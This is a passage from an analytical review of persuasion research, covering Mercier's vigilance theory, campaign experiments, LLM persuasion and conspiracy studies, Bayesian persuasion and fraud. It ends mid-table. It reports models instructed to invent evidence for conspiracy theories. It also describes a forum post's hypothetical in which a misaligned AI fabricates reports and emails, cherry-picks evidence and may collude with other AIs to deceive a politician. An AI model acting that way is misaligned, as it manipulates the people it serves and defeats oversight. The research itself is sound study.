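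In the studies of lying, however, the experimenters told the children that the speaker was a liar or meant to deceive them. Real liars hide this, and Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that even trained adults are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour. The check on interests therefore works mainly when listeners know what the speaker has to gain. The daughter would discount the doctor's advice if she knew that the hospital was short of beds, but she would be unlikely to learn this by watching him speak.

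**The quality of the argument.** A good argument can overcome the other checks, because listeners can examine it for themselves. Mercier's main evidence comes from short logic and mathematics problems that most people get wrong with great confidence. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but they can see their mistake once someone points out that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Mercier reports that people readily change their answers to such problems when they hear a good argument.

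Such problems are unusually favourable to his view because anyone can verify every step. The daughter cannot verify the doctor's claim that few patients like her mother leave hospital, so how she judges his argument depends partly on how competent she thinks he is.

### Propaganda and election campaigns

If people check messages in these ways, mass persuasion should mostly fail. An advertisement comes from someone with an obvious interest and has no time for a long argument, so it should persuade only people who already like what it says. Mercier cites the Korean War, when captors starved and beat prisoners and made them read Mao for hours, but almost none of the prisoners became communists. He also notes that the original claims that hidden messages in films made audiences buy Coca-Cola were made up. An article in UnHerd based on an interview with Mercier adds that Nazi propaganda and Hitler's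 speeches did not win over most people. But a political movement can take power without persuading most people, so this example is less reassuring than the others.

Elections provide better evidence because researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine original studies. The table shows the average effects calculated from the existing research, in percentage points of support for the campaign's side.

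| Type of election and timing | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

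An effect of 0.13 points means a campaign changes the choice of about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman think the evidence supports a figure of one in 175 at most.

Few of the earlier studies had measured face-to-face persuasion precisely, so most of the new ones tested it. In the randomised experiments, a canvassing organisation recruited voters by post into an opinion survey. Its canvassers then delivered either a persuasive message or a placebo message at the door, and voters who answered the door took further surveys. When Kalla and Broockman combined these studies with the earlier ones, the average effect of personal contact in the last two months of a campaign was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, so the small average effect was not simply due to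 poor canvassing.

These results fit Mercier's view, but they do not show that his four checks produced them. Kalla and Broockman have a simpler explanation. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have heard the main arguments from the news, and most of them can tell from the party label which candidate they prefer. Campaigns have more influence in primaries, because all the candidates belong to the same party, and on ballot measures, because these have no party label. They can also shift opinion earlier in a general election, but the effect fades. Canvassing in late August 2016 increased support for the Democratic candidate for senator in Ohio by about six points, but the increase had disappeared by election day.

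There were a few exceptions close to election day. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who agreed with it. Many had not realised that their Republican senator did not consistently share their view. The letters corrected this mistake and moved support by 3.9 points. The canvassing organisation also used its early experiments to identify which voters were responding. Kalla and Broockman estimate that, in one state, choosing voters this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polling and intuition. They warn that the exceptions could be flukes, and some of the evidence comes from comparisons without random assignment.

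If the Oregon result is real, a persuader can do much better than average by finding people who lack one relevant fact and supplying it. Even then, the letters changed the vote of only about one recipient in 25. The experiments measured the effects of single contacts from strangers, so they provide little evidence about what a persuader could achieve over many conversations.

### How the view explains apparent gullibility

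Millions of people believe in conspiracies or quack medicine, which seems to contradict Mercier's view. Mercier answers in part that people often hold such beliefs without acting on them. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold just as confidently but which have little effect on what they do. For example, an employee who has seen her boss shredding documents is afraid and keeps quiet, but someone who believes that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 will say so in public, apparently without fearing that the agency will kill him for it.

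A reflective belief may also bring social benefits. When a North Korean official announced that Kim Jong Un could teleport, he was probably competing with other officials to look loyal. Mercier thinks people check claims more carefully when a mistake would harm them, so they can safely be careless about a belief of this kind. His view implies that people would be especially careful when making a high-stakes decision.

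Bloodletting is a difficult case for that prediction. Patients acted on their belief in it, and some died. Doctors took about two and a half litres of blood from George Washington during his last illness. Mercier replies that nobody had to talk people into it. About a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, most without having heard of the Greek and Roman physicians who wrote about it. The practice appeals to people because removing something bad from a sick body seems sensible. The elaborate theories came later and justified what people already wanted to do. He explains vaccine refusal similarly, since people in many countries share the reluctance but give very different reasons for it.

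This may mean that persuaders deserve much less of the blame, but it also shows that people can believe a false claim that already seems right to them, even when the stakes are high. A persuader could exploit this by finding a mistaken intuition and recommending what follows from it.

In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s, strangers did persuade people to do something they found distressing. A scientist urged volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. More than 60% are usually said to have continued to the maximum, but Mercier points out that many volunteers suspected a trick, and that only about a quarter of those who reported no doubts continued that far. The scientist also had to argue that the research was important, because volunteers tended to refuse when they were simply ordered to continue.

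The lower figure depends on what people said afterwards, and those who had given the maximum shock had an obvious reason to claim they had never believed the shocks were real. Even a quarter would be a large share for a conversation with a stranger about something so serious.

Mercier admits that he has no good explanation for the popularity of homoeopathy in France. He also thinks people often fail to notice when several speakers are repeating the same source, and so mistake one person's claim for independent agreement. His theory may also be hard to disprove. If a false belief has no effect on behaviour, Mercier can call it reflective, and if it does, he can say that people were already inclined to accept it. The clearest evidence against him would be people who accept a stranger's false story and suffer serious harm in pursuit of something they had not wanted beforehand.

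### Con artists and shamans

The blog Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* agrees with Mercier that people are not especially gullible, but argues that deception often succeeds, and more often than he thinks. Mercier's book opens with his account of giving twenty euros for a taxi to a well-dressed man who falsely claimed to be a doctor with an emergency and no wallet. In about 1850 Samuel Thompson, the first person to be called a con man, approached strangers as if he knew them and asked whether they trusted him with their watches. Some handed them over and never saw them again.

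Mercier argues that Thompson's victims handed over their watches because refusing would have been embarrassing. They may not have fully trusted him, but they were afraid of insulting a man who looked respectable and might be an old acquaintance. This explanation is consistent with the claim that people are not gullible, but it also suggests that a speaker who wants a particular decision may not need the listener to believe anything.

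The reviewer also mentions shamans, who in many societies claim to control illness or the weather. Competition and sceptical audiences push them towards more impressive performances, so vigilance may make deceivers fewer but more skilled. Mercier could answer with Sperber's (2013) argument in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that most speakers tell the truth largely because listeners would catch many lies. Both claims could be true, since vigilance could keep most conversations honest while leaving a few specialists who are very good at getting round it. Neither side counts successful deceptions, and studies of fraud victims are a better guide to how much these specialists can obtain.

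### Whether AI triggers the checks

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that conversational AI may not trigger the checks. People evolved and learned to judge other people, for whom fluency and patience take effort. Someone who speaks fluently about kidney disease has usually studied it, and someone who listens patiently for an hour probably cares. A language model can easily produce fluent and patient replies, whether or not they are correct. Maynard calls these qualities "honest non-signals" because the system really is fluent and helpful, but this does not indicate knowledge or goodwill as it would in a person.

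Each part of the hypothesis roughly matches one of Mercier's checks. Fluency makes the system look competent. The system has no visible interest in the outcome, although the company that runs it may have one. Training also tends to make models agree with their users, so their answers will often seem plausible. A user who asks the model whether an argument is any good is relying on the model to evaluate it.

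Maynard offers a hypothesis but no new data, and says researchers have yet to test it directly. The supporting evidence comes from studies designed for other purposes. One, with 666 participants, found that people who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike critical thinking use AI more. Maynard also speculates that well-educated users could be more vulnerable because they use AI more and are confident they would notice a problem.

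Maynard's hypothesis covers AI designed to be helpful and leaves deliberate manipulation aside. Maynard expects weaker effects when users know that they are making an important decision, have been warned about the system, know the subject well or compare several sources. The hypothesis therefore gives more reason to worry about beliefs that people absorb from casual questions than about the daughter's decision at the hospital. But such beliefs could affect her decision if she spent the previous month asking an AI system about her mother's illness.

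Mercier could reply that people accept a claim only if it fits what they already believe, no matter who makes it, and that they can learn to distrust AI as they learned to distrust advertisements. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is a more direct challenge to his view because it concerns models arguing for falsehoods. Mercier could answer that conspiracy theories are typical reflective beliefs, which people can adopt at no risk to themselves.

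Mercier's own account still allows for a very capable speaker to fool people. He thinks strong arguments cause the largest changes of mind, and listeners can reject a bad argument only if they can find what is wrong with it. Anyone can do the sum in the bat and ball problem, but a speaker who knew far more than the listener could build a false argument whose errors only an expert would recognise. The listener might accept it even after checking it as carefully as they could.

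## The view that information is what changes minds

Many people hold opinions on matters they know little about. According to the information view, this is the main reason a speaker can persuade them. They have never heard the facts that count against their opinion, and when someone supplies those facts, they revise it at least a little. The letters to voters in Oregon fit this view because they told people something about their senator that many had not known. If the view is right, a speaker's persuasiveness depends mostly on how many relevant facts they know and how quickly they can find one that answers a listener's doubt, and much less on eloquence or psychological insight.

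The main rival to this view in political science is the theory of motivated reasoning. Its supporters think people accept evidence that suits their political group and dismiss the rest, so a persuader should appeal to the listener's identity and values. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite earlier experiments that count against this theory. In those experiments, new information shifted people's political attitudes in the direction it supported, largely regardless of their background or earlier views.

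Mercier also thinks that good arguments change minds, but he expects most mass persuasion to fail. These views are compatible if most mass persuasion contains little new information, as in the last weeks of an election campaign. A long conversation with a very well-informed speaker, however, might give the listener a great deal of new information.

### Eight strategies tested on British adults

Language models made it possible to test this view on a large scale, because researchers can tell a model to argue in a particular way thousands of times. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues covered more than 91,000 persuasive conversations between UK adults and 19 models, on 707 political positions. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Averaged over all the versions tested, a conversation moved agreement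 by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed.

In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions at random. The plain instruction was only to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to present the position in terms of the listener's own moral values, or to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions and listens without judging. The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. The instructions to appeal to moral values and to use deep canvassing did worse than the plain one.

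The researchers also tried to improve the models through training and through personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known about the listener.

| Change to the AI | Added effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence, compared with the plain instruction | 2.29 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model rates most persuasive (open models) | 2.32 |
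| The same method (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Training on 9,000 highly persuasive earlier conversations | 0.26 (may be chance) |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The second and third rows describe reward modelling. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At every turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. The developer's own training can matter more than reward modelling. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but had received different training from OpenAI differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI with the best combination of model, training, instruction and personalisation would move people by 15.9 points on average and initial opponents by 26.1.

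The small effect of personalisation counts against the view that persuasion depends on finding each listener's weak spot. The researchers gave models the participant's initial rating and explanation of it. In other versions, they also used facts such as age, gender and party in training. No method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages customised for American readers were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This suggests that the same facts tend to persuade most people. It is compatible with the two groups that Moore and colleagues found, since people can differ in how much they change their minds without differing much in which arguments persuade them.

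Much of the effect did not require a conversation. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking to the same model moved them 2.9 points more. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, but their study was much smaller and could more easily have missed a difference of this size.

These results compare strategies only as language models carry them out, so storytelling could look weak because a model tells dull stories. The 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders provides some evidence from people. Most of the human conversations came from persuaders who said they had relied on stories, the listener's values or careful listening more than on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues report that these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so the two groups may have differed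 in other ways.

A more serious doubt is about why facts persuade. Instructions that led the models to make more fact-checkable claims also tended to produce larger shifts. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) mention three possible explanations. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. But listeners might also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. If so, they would be using the peripheral route of the elaboration likelihood model, and the results would support the view that cues steer judgement. Researchers cannot tell from the contest which explanation is right, but they could find out by comparing a long list of weak or irrelevant facts with a short list of strong ones.

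### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Opinions about a single policy may be easier to change than a choice between two famous candidates. Lin and colleagues tested the harder case in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to the journal's commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The researchers told the AI to be respectful, keep to facts and adapt its arguments to the person's stated preferences.

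A conversation with the AI raised support for its candidate by about two to three points on a 100-point scale, and had more effect on people who opposed that candidate than on those who already agreed. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking with the AI for about six minutes. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), supporters of opposing parties in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. Vargiu and Nai report a shift of at least 10 points in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

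Kalla and Broockman found a similar pattern for human canvassers, and the same two explanations could apply here. Americans may have had little left to learn about Trump, as the information view implies, or party loyalty may have kept their views from changing. The AI's larger effects do not show that it would change more votes than a canvasser, because a three-point shift on a scale leaves most people preferring the same candidate.

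Lin and colleagues classified the AI's messages by 27 rhetorical strategies. Supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of persuasion, whereas emotional appeals and attempts to answer objections in advance were less persuasive. Conversations about policy also had more effect than those about the candidates' personalities. The AI chose most of these strategies itself, so the link between facts and persuasion may partly reflect the listeners or topics that led it to use more facts. The British experiment is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers assigned the strategy at random.

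### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a severe test of this view, since believers have a reputation for explaining away any evidence against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which short conversations with an AI substantially reduced such beliefs. Researchers varied the AI's instructions and found that facts and evidence were the main reason it succeeded. The arguments also worked on participants who thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on special trust in AI.

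In those experiments the AI could draw on decades of published work about subjects such as the Kennedy assassination. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested what would happen when hardly any facts were available. They recruited Americans with conspiratorial views about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, and began each experiment within a week of the event. Some participants talked to an AI that argued against their theory, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to an AI about something else.

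Arguing with the AI reduced belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale in the Trump experiment (472 people) and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment (1,042 people), compared with the unrelated conversation. The researchers found no reliable difference between supporters of different parties, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of motivated reasoning.

The list of facts did much worse, reducing belief by only about one point in each experiment, so the known facts were not enough by themselves. The AI could connect them to the particular theory a participant had described, or point out that an unanswered question is not evidence of a plot. In the Trump conversations it used facts and reasoning less than in earlier conversations about well-known conspiracies, and spent more time on how little anyone yet knew, on questions and on the need for reliable sources. It seems fair to count "nobody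 has found any evidence for this" as information, as a defender of the information view might, but the view then becomes a claim about arguments in general, and it is less clear that knowing more facts makes a speaker persuasive.

If facts and arguments can remove a false belief, a speaker may be able to create one with something that looks like facts and arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a retitled version of the paper that challenged Mercier's view. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI with permission to lie argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. Average belief started at 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points among those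 who heard the case for the theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against it, and the difference between the two effects was small enough to be chance. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, gave similar results.

The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show: arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments in favour moved 7% that far. Yet participants rated the arguments in favour as slightly stronger and said they had learned more from them.

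The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. In a second conversation after the experiment, an AI told participants that the first conversation had misled them and corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant initially put the chance that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49%. They raised it to 99% after reading evidence that GPT-4o had invented, then lowered it to 10% after the correction. This fits the idea that people follow the information they receive. But the correction included an admission of deceit, which gave participants a strong reason to reject everything they had just been told. It also came immediately, whereas a victim of real deception might wait years for such an admission.

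Most of these people began near the middle of the scale, where there is room to move either way. The results therefore do not show that an AI could convert someone who firmly rejects a conspiracy theory.

### How chosen evidence can steer a perfect reasoner

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a speaker can persuade even someone who weighs evidence perfectly, so the people in these experiments need not have been careless. The listener in their model updates her beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require, and she knows that the speaker is trying to influence her.

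In their example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. She thinks a wrongful conviction is as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

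The judge would acquit everyone if the prosecutor did nothing, and would convict only the 30% who are guilty if he ran a perfect investigation. He can get more convictions with a test that flags every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. The table shows what happens to 100 such defendants.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
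| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty, so a flag raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 50% and she convicts. The model assumes she convicts when the two verdicts seem equally good, but the prosecutor could break the tie by flagging very slightly fewer innocent people. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows only 30% are guilty.

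The fraction 3/7 comes from Bayes's rule. If the test flags a share q of innocent defendants, the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

The prosecutor wants the largest q that keeps this probability at or above 0.5. Setting the probability to 0.5 gives 0.7q = 0.3, so q = 3/7.

No honestly reported test could produce convictions in more than 60% of cases. A perfect reasoner's beliefs after the possible results must average out to her belief beforehand, which here is 30%. This test leaves her 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%, which averages to 30%. Because she convicts only when she is at least 50% sure, convicting more often would push the average above 30%.

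The prosecutor gives the judge real evidence, but only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. If the judge had acquitted everyone, 70 of her 100 verdicts would have been right. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so 70 verdicts are still right.

The same reasoning limits persuasion in any two-way choice like this one. When the listener's initial belief is below her threshold for acting, the probability that the speaker gets the action he wants is at most her initial belief divided by that threshold. If the judge required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could obtain convictions in only 33% of cases, hardly more than the 30% that a perfect investigation would produce. A speaker therefore gains little by this method when the listener demands strong evidence before taking an irreversible step, unless that person's initial belief is already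 close to the threshold.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the speaker cannot change the listener's average belief. He can only make her belief land just above the threshold as often as possible. The result also requires that the listener can trust the test, so the prosecutor in their example may not hide or alter what he finds. If he could quietly repeat a test until it flagged the defendant, the judge would learn very little from a flag and would have reason to ignore it.

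Real speakers are seldom bound in this way. A doctor who mentions only one of several facts chooses it after learning them all, and the patient's daughter does not know what rule he followed. If she assumes he has told her everything important, he can shift her belief in whichever direction he likes.

Something similar must have happened in the conspiracy experiments. Even the prosecutor's biased test moves the judge towards the truth on average. When defendants are innocent, her average belief in their guilt falls from 30% to about 21%. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI raised participants' average belief in their theories, even though an automated fact-checker rated 91% of those theories as false. If the participants had been perfect reasoners who knew how the researchers had instructed the AI, their average belief could not have risen this way. They probably took the AI's claims for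 a fair selection of the evidence.

### Whether truth limits a persuader

The psychologist Tom Stafford, of the University of Sheffield, finds the AI results reassuring. He argues in *Language models are persuasive* that the models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, not with magic words. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes his later comment on the 2026 contest, in which he reasons that if persuasion requires evidence, what a speaker can reasonably claim limits what anyone will come to believe.

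The argument works if true conclusions usually have better evidence than false ones and if listeners can tell real evidence from invented evidence. The second condition looks doubtful. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims in each of 13 groups of conversations with the average shift in attitudes. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in attitude shift between groups (R² = 0.89). When they counted only accurate claims, the figure fell to 75%. If listeners had filtered out the errors, the count of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the count of all claims.

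The gap between 89% and 75% is weak evidence by itself, because there are only thirteen averages and groups that made more accurate claims generally made more claims of every kind. But other results from the same study support it. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Some of the errors, such as a slightly wrong percentage, may have been too minor to affect the argument, but listeners provided little check on accuracy.

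Persuaders do not seem to gain much by lying, however. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than when it was told to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The most persuasive versions of the AI did make more errors. For example, telling a recent version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts lowered the accuracy of its claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers think the errors were more likely a by-product of making so many claims than a cause of the extra persuasion. They estimate that the most persuasive combination made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average version made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combination therefore made about three times as many accurate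 claims as the average version, as well as more inaccurate ones.

The conspiracy experiments are a stronger test because most of the theories were false and the models freely made false claims. Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for the participant's theory and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
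| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Among the three models that usually followed the instruction, the one that lied least had the largest effect. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief in it fell. The models differ in many ways besides honesty, but nothing in the table suggests that more lying produces more persuasion.

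In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This made no clear difference when it argued against a theory, but when it argued in favour, its effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The effect fell partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of these conversations, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. The average number of checkable claims per conversation, counting both sides of the argument, hardly changed (12.6 without the instruction and 12.0 with it). This suggests that listeners respond to the content of the claims as well as their number.

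Stafford's limit therefore applies to an honest speaker arguing for something false, but it does not protect the listener from someone willing to invent evidence. It is also incomplete, since the truthful AI still raised belief. Costello and colleagues think it did so by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out their context or place two true claims side by side to imply a third. The AI that was free to lie raised belief by more than 10 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

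Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with any of the four models. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people can come to believe a false claim more strongly without becoming much more willing to share it.

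Many decisions depend on more than whether a single claim is true. David Rand, who co-wrote both 2025 studies, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built from accurate claims can still mislead by omission. A doctor who used only the hopeful or only the grim sentence from the resuscitation survey could mislead without saying anything false.

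## The view that trust and dependence matter more than eloquence

Facts change someone's mind only if that person believes them. Few people can check what a doctor or a financial adviser tells them, so they have to judge the source instead. From this, some people conclude that a brilliant speech seldom changes a high-stakes decision, and that the speakers who do change one are usually those the listener has come to rely on over months or years.

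Trust here means expecting a source to be right and to mean well, while dependence means needing the source, whether or not one trusts it. The daughter at the hospital might trust a family doctor who has treated her mother for twenty years, and believe the doctor's forecast without seeing any figures. She depends on the hospital consultant, whom she met yesterday, because nobody else can tell her how her mother is doing. Either doctor could influence her without being eloquent.

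*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post from the time of the early language model GPT-3, stresses that most persuaders have little time. A canvasser talks to a voter for a few minutes, while a spouse has years and probably has far more influence, although good data are hard to get. A source that people keep consulting also doesn't need to convince them permanently, because it can renew its influence before the effect wears off. The post accepts the evolutionary argument that people should be hard to manipulate, but applies it only to short conversations with speakers they have no reason to trust.

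### An AI adviser and a politician

A 2026 forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that advise governments. "Misaligned" means pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. In the post's hypothetical example, a politician's AI is trying to turn her against a loyal, longtime adviser. She has learned to listen to the AI because she once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

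Over a month, the AI tells her that the adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think-tank report that describes his foreign-policy advice as poor. Voters' emails, some of them fake, demand action on an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks for the evidence in his favour, the AI gives her the weakest it can find.

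The argument has five premises.

1. Officials will use AI for a growing share of their work.
2. The AI will usually be right, so trusting it will normally pay.
3. It will select and summarise much of what its user reads, including the evidence against its own claims.
4. It will influence the user's staff, allies and voters, so a false claim will seem to have independent support.
5. The false claim will look like all the true ones, so the user will have no particular reason to check it.

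The author concludes that such an AI could get most people to do something they would now think slightly crazy, such as dismissing a loyal adviser, though it could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The author does not test these claims, and assumes that the AI outperforms people at every job they can do remotely, that it is trying to deceive, and that the government has taken no precautions.

A calculation shows why a record of being right matters so much. Suppose the politician thinks there is a 5% chance that her adviser is disloyal, and would dismiss him if that chance passed 50%. She believes the AI would accuse 90% of disloyal advisers and 1% of loyal ones. By Bayes's rule, an accusation raises her estimate to

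(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 83%

and she dismisses him. If she thought the AI accused 10% of loyal advisers, the same words would raise her estimate to only 32%, and he would keep his job. In truth the AI would have accused him whatever he had done, so the accusation is worthless as evidence. She reasons correctly from a mistaken opinion of the source.

### Objections to the argument

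Governments are often slow to adopt new technology, which casts doubt on the first premise. The author replies that adoption is already under way. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the language model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Using AI on a network is very different from letting it judge colleagues, but some officials have already acted on its output without checking it. A reader commenting on the post mentions British police who banned Israeli fans from a football match, citing an earlier visit that an AI had made up.

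One objection to the second premise is that an AI's success in forecasting repair bills is little evidence that it can judge a person's loyalty. Another reader points out that politicians already have technical advisers who exaggerate threats in their own field and have influence without being "extremely persuasive". The author answers that an AI would be both assistant and adviser, and would take over much of the thinking that politicians now do themselves, such as working out who has a reason to mislead them. The reader accepts that politicians would be tempted to defer to such a system, but would not call this persuasion.

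If persuasion means changing what someone does through communication, it includes getting them to follow bad advice because they trust its source. The distinction between trust and eloquence still matters for testing, because a debate in front of strangers measures how well an AI argues but shows little about how far people would defer to it after a year of good advice.

The politician also has sources that the AI doesn't control. She can read a newspaper or ask the adviser for his side. The author expects the AI to summarise most of what reaches her, perhaps unfairly, and thinks she would treat the adviser's denial as one argument against many. But the adviser also has a long record with her. If trust is as powerful as this view implies, she should be slow to believe accusations against him.

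Involving more people makes the deception riskier. If five colleagues each had an independent 20% chance of noticing something wrong, the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A rival AI system might also expose the lie. The author replies that the colleagues would be relying on the same AI, so their chances of noticing would not be independent. Rival systems might collude or never see each other's work, and a politician who saw two of them disagree might side with the one she already trusted. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since the author leaves open how likely AI systems are to collude.

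Finally, the politician could save her scepticism for the few decisions that are hard to reverse. The author thinks she might well spend an evening worrying about this decision and still defer to the AI, which has the best record of her advisers. Or she might not see the decision as unusual. A second opinion from someone outside the AI's influence would help, but only if she thought to ask for one.

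### Investment and romance fraud

Fraudsters have used a cruder form of this method on a very large scale. In romance-baiting fraud, someone befriends or courts a stranger online over weeks or months, then recommends a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five victims and 145 people from inside these operations in Southeast Asia. Traffickers had forced many of these insiders to work there.

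In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff only found targets and built trust. Victims who invested saw small gains at first and could often withdraw them, so the scheme built a record of success, much as the politician's AI did. This staffing suggests that the scheme depended mostly on trust. However, managers reserved the final stage for their most skilled staff, who had to improvise and read the victim's doubts closely. Skill in conversation still seems to matter when the victim is deciding whether to pay.

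The decisions are serious. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists the following reported losses for 2025.

| Type of fraud | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | about $118,500 |
| Romance and confidence | 23,159 | $929 million | about $40,100 |

A few huge losses can raise such averages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer-protection agency, gives a much lower figure of $2,020 per person for romance scams, which is probably a median, although FTC (2026) does not call it one. Reported losses from all types of fraud came to about $16 billion in the FTC's data. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an official says this is only a fraction of the true amount because many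 victims never report their losses.

Victims often keep trusting the fraudster until someone else intervenes. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being defrauded. One was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. They were not a random sample of victims, because the FBI was trying to reach people before they lost more.

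Losses this large count against Mercier's idea that people check claims carefully when a mistake would hurt them. He could answer that the victims already wanted money or company, and no longer thought of the fraudster as a stranger when they paid.

### Many targets and one chosen target

Fraud can be very profitable even if almost everyone resists it. Suppose a fraudster sends a million messages and 1,000 people eventually pay $2,000 each. If the operation costs $500,000, the profit is $1.5 million. These numbers are invented, but the stages resemble those Gressel and colleagues describe.

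| Stage | People who reach it | Share of them who eventually pay |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a message | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
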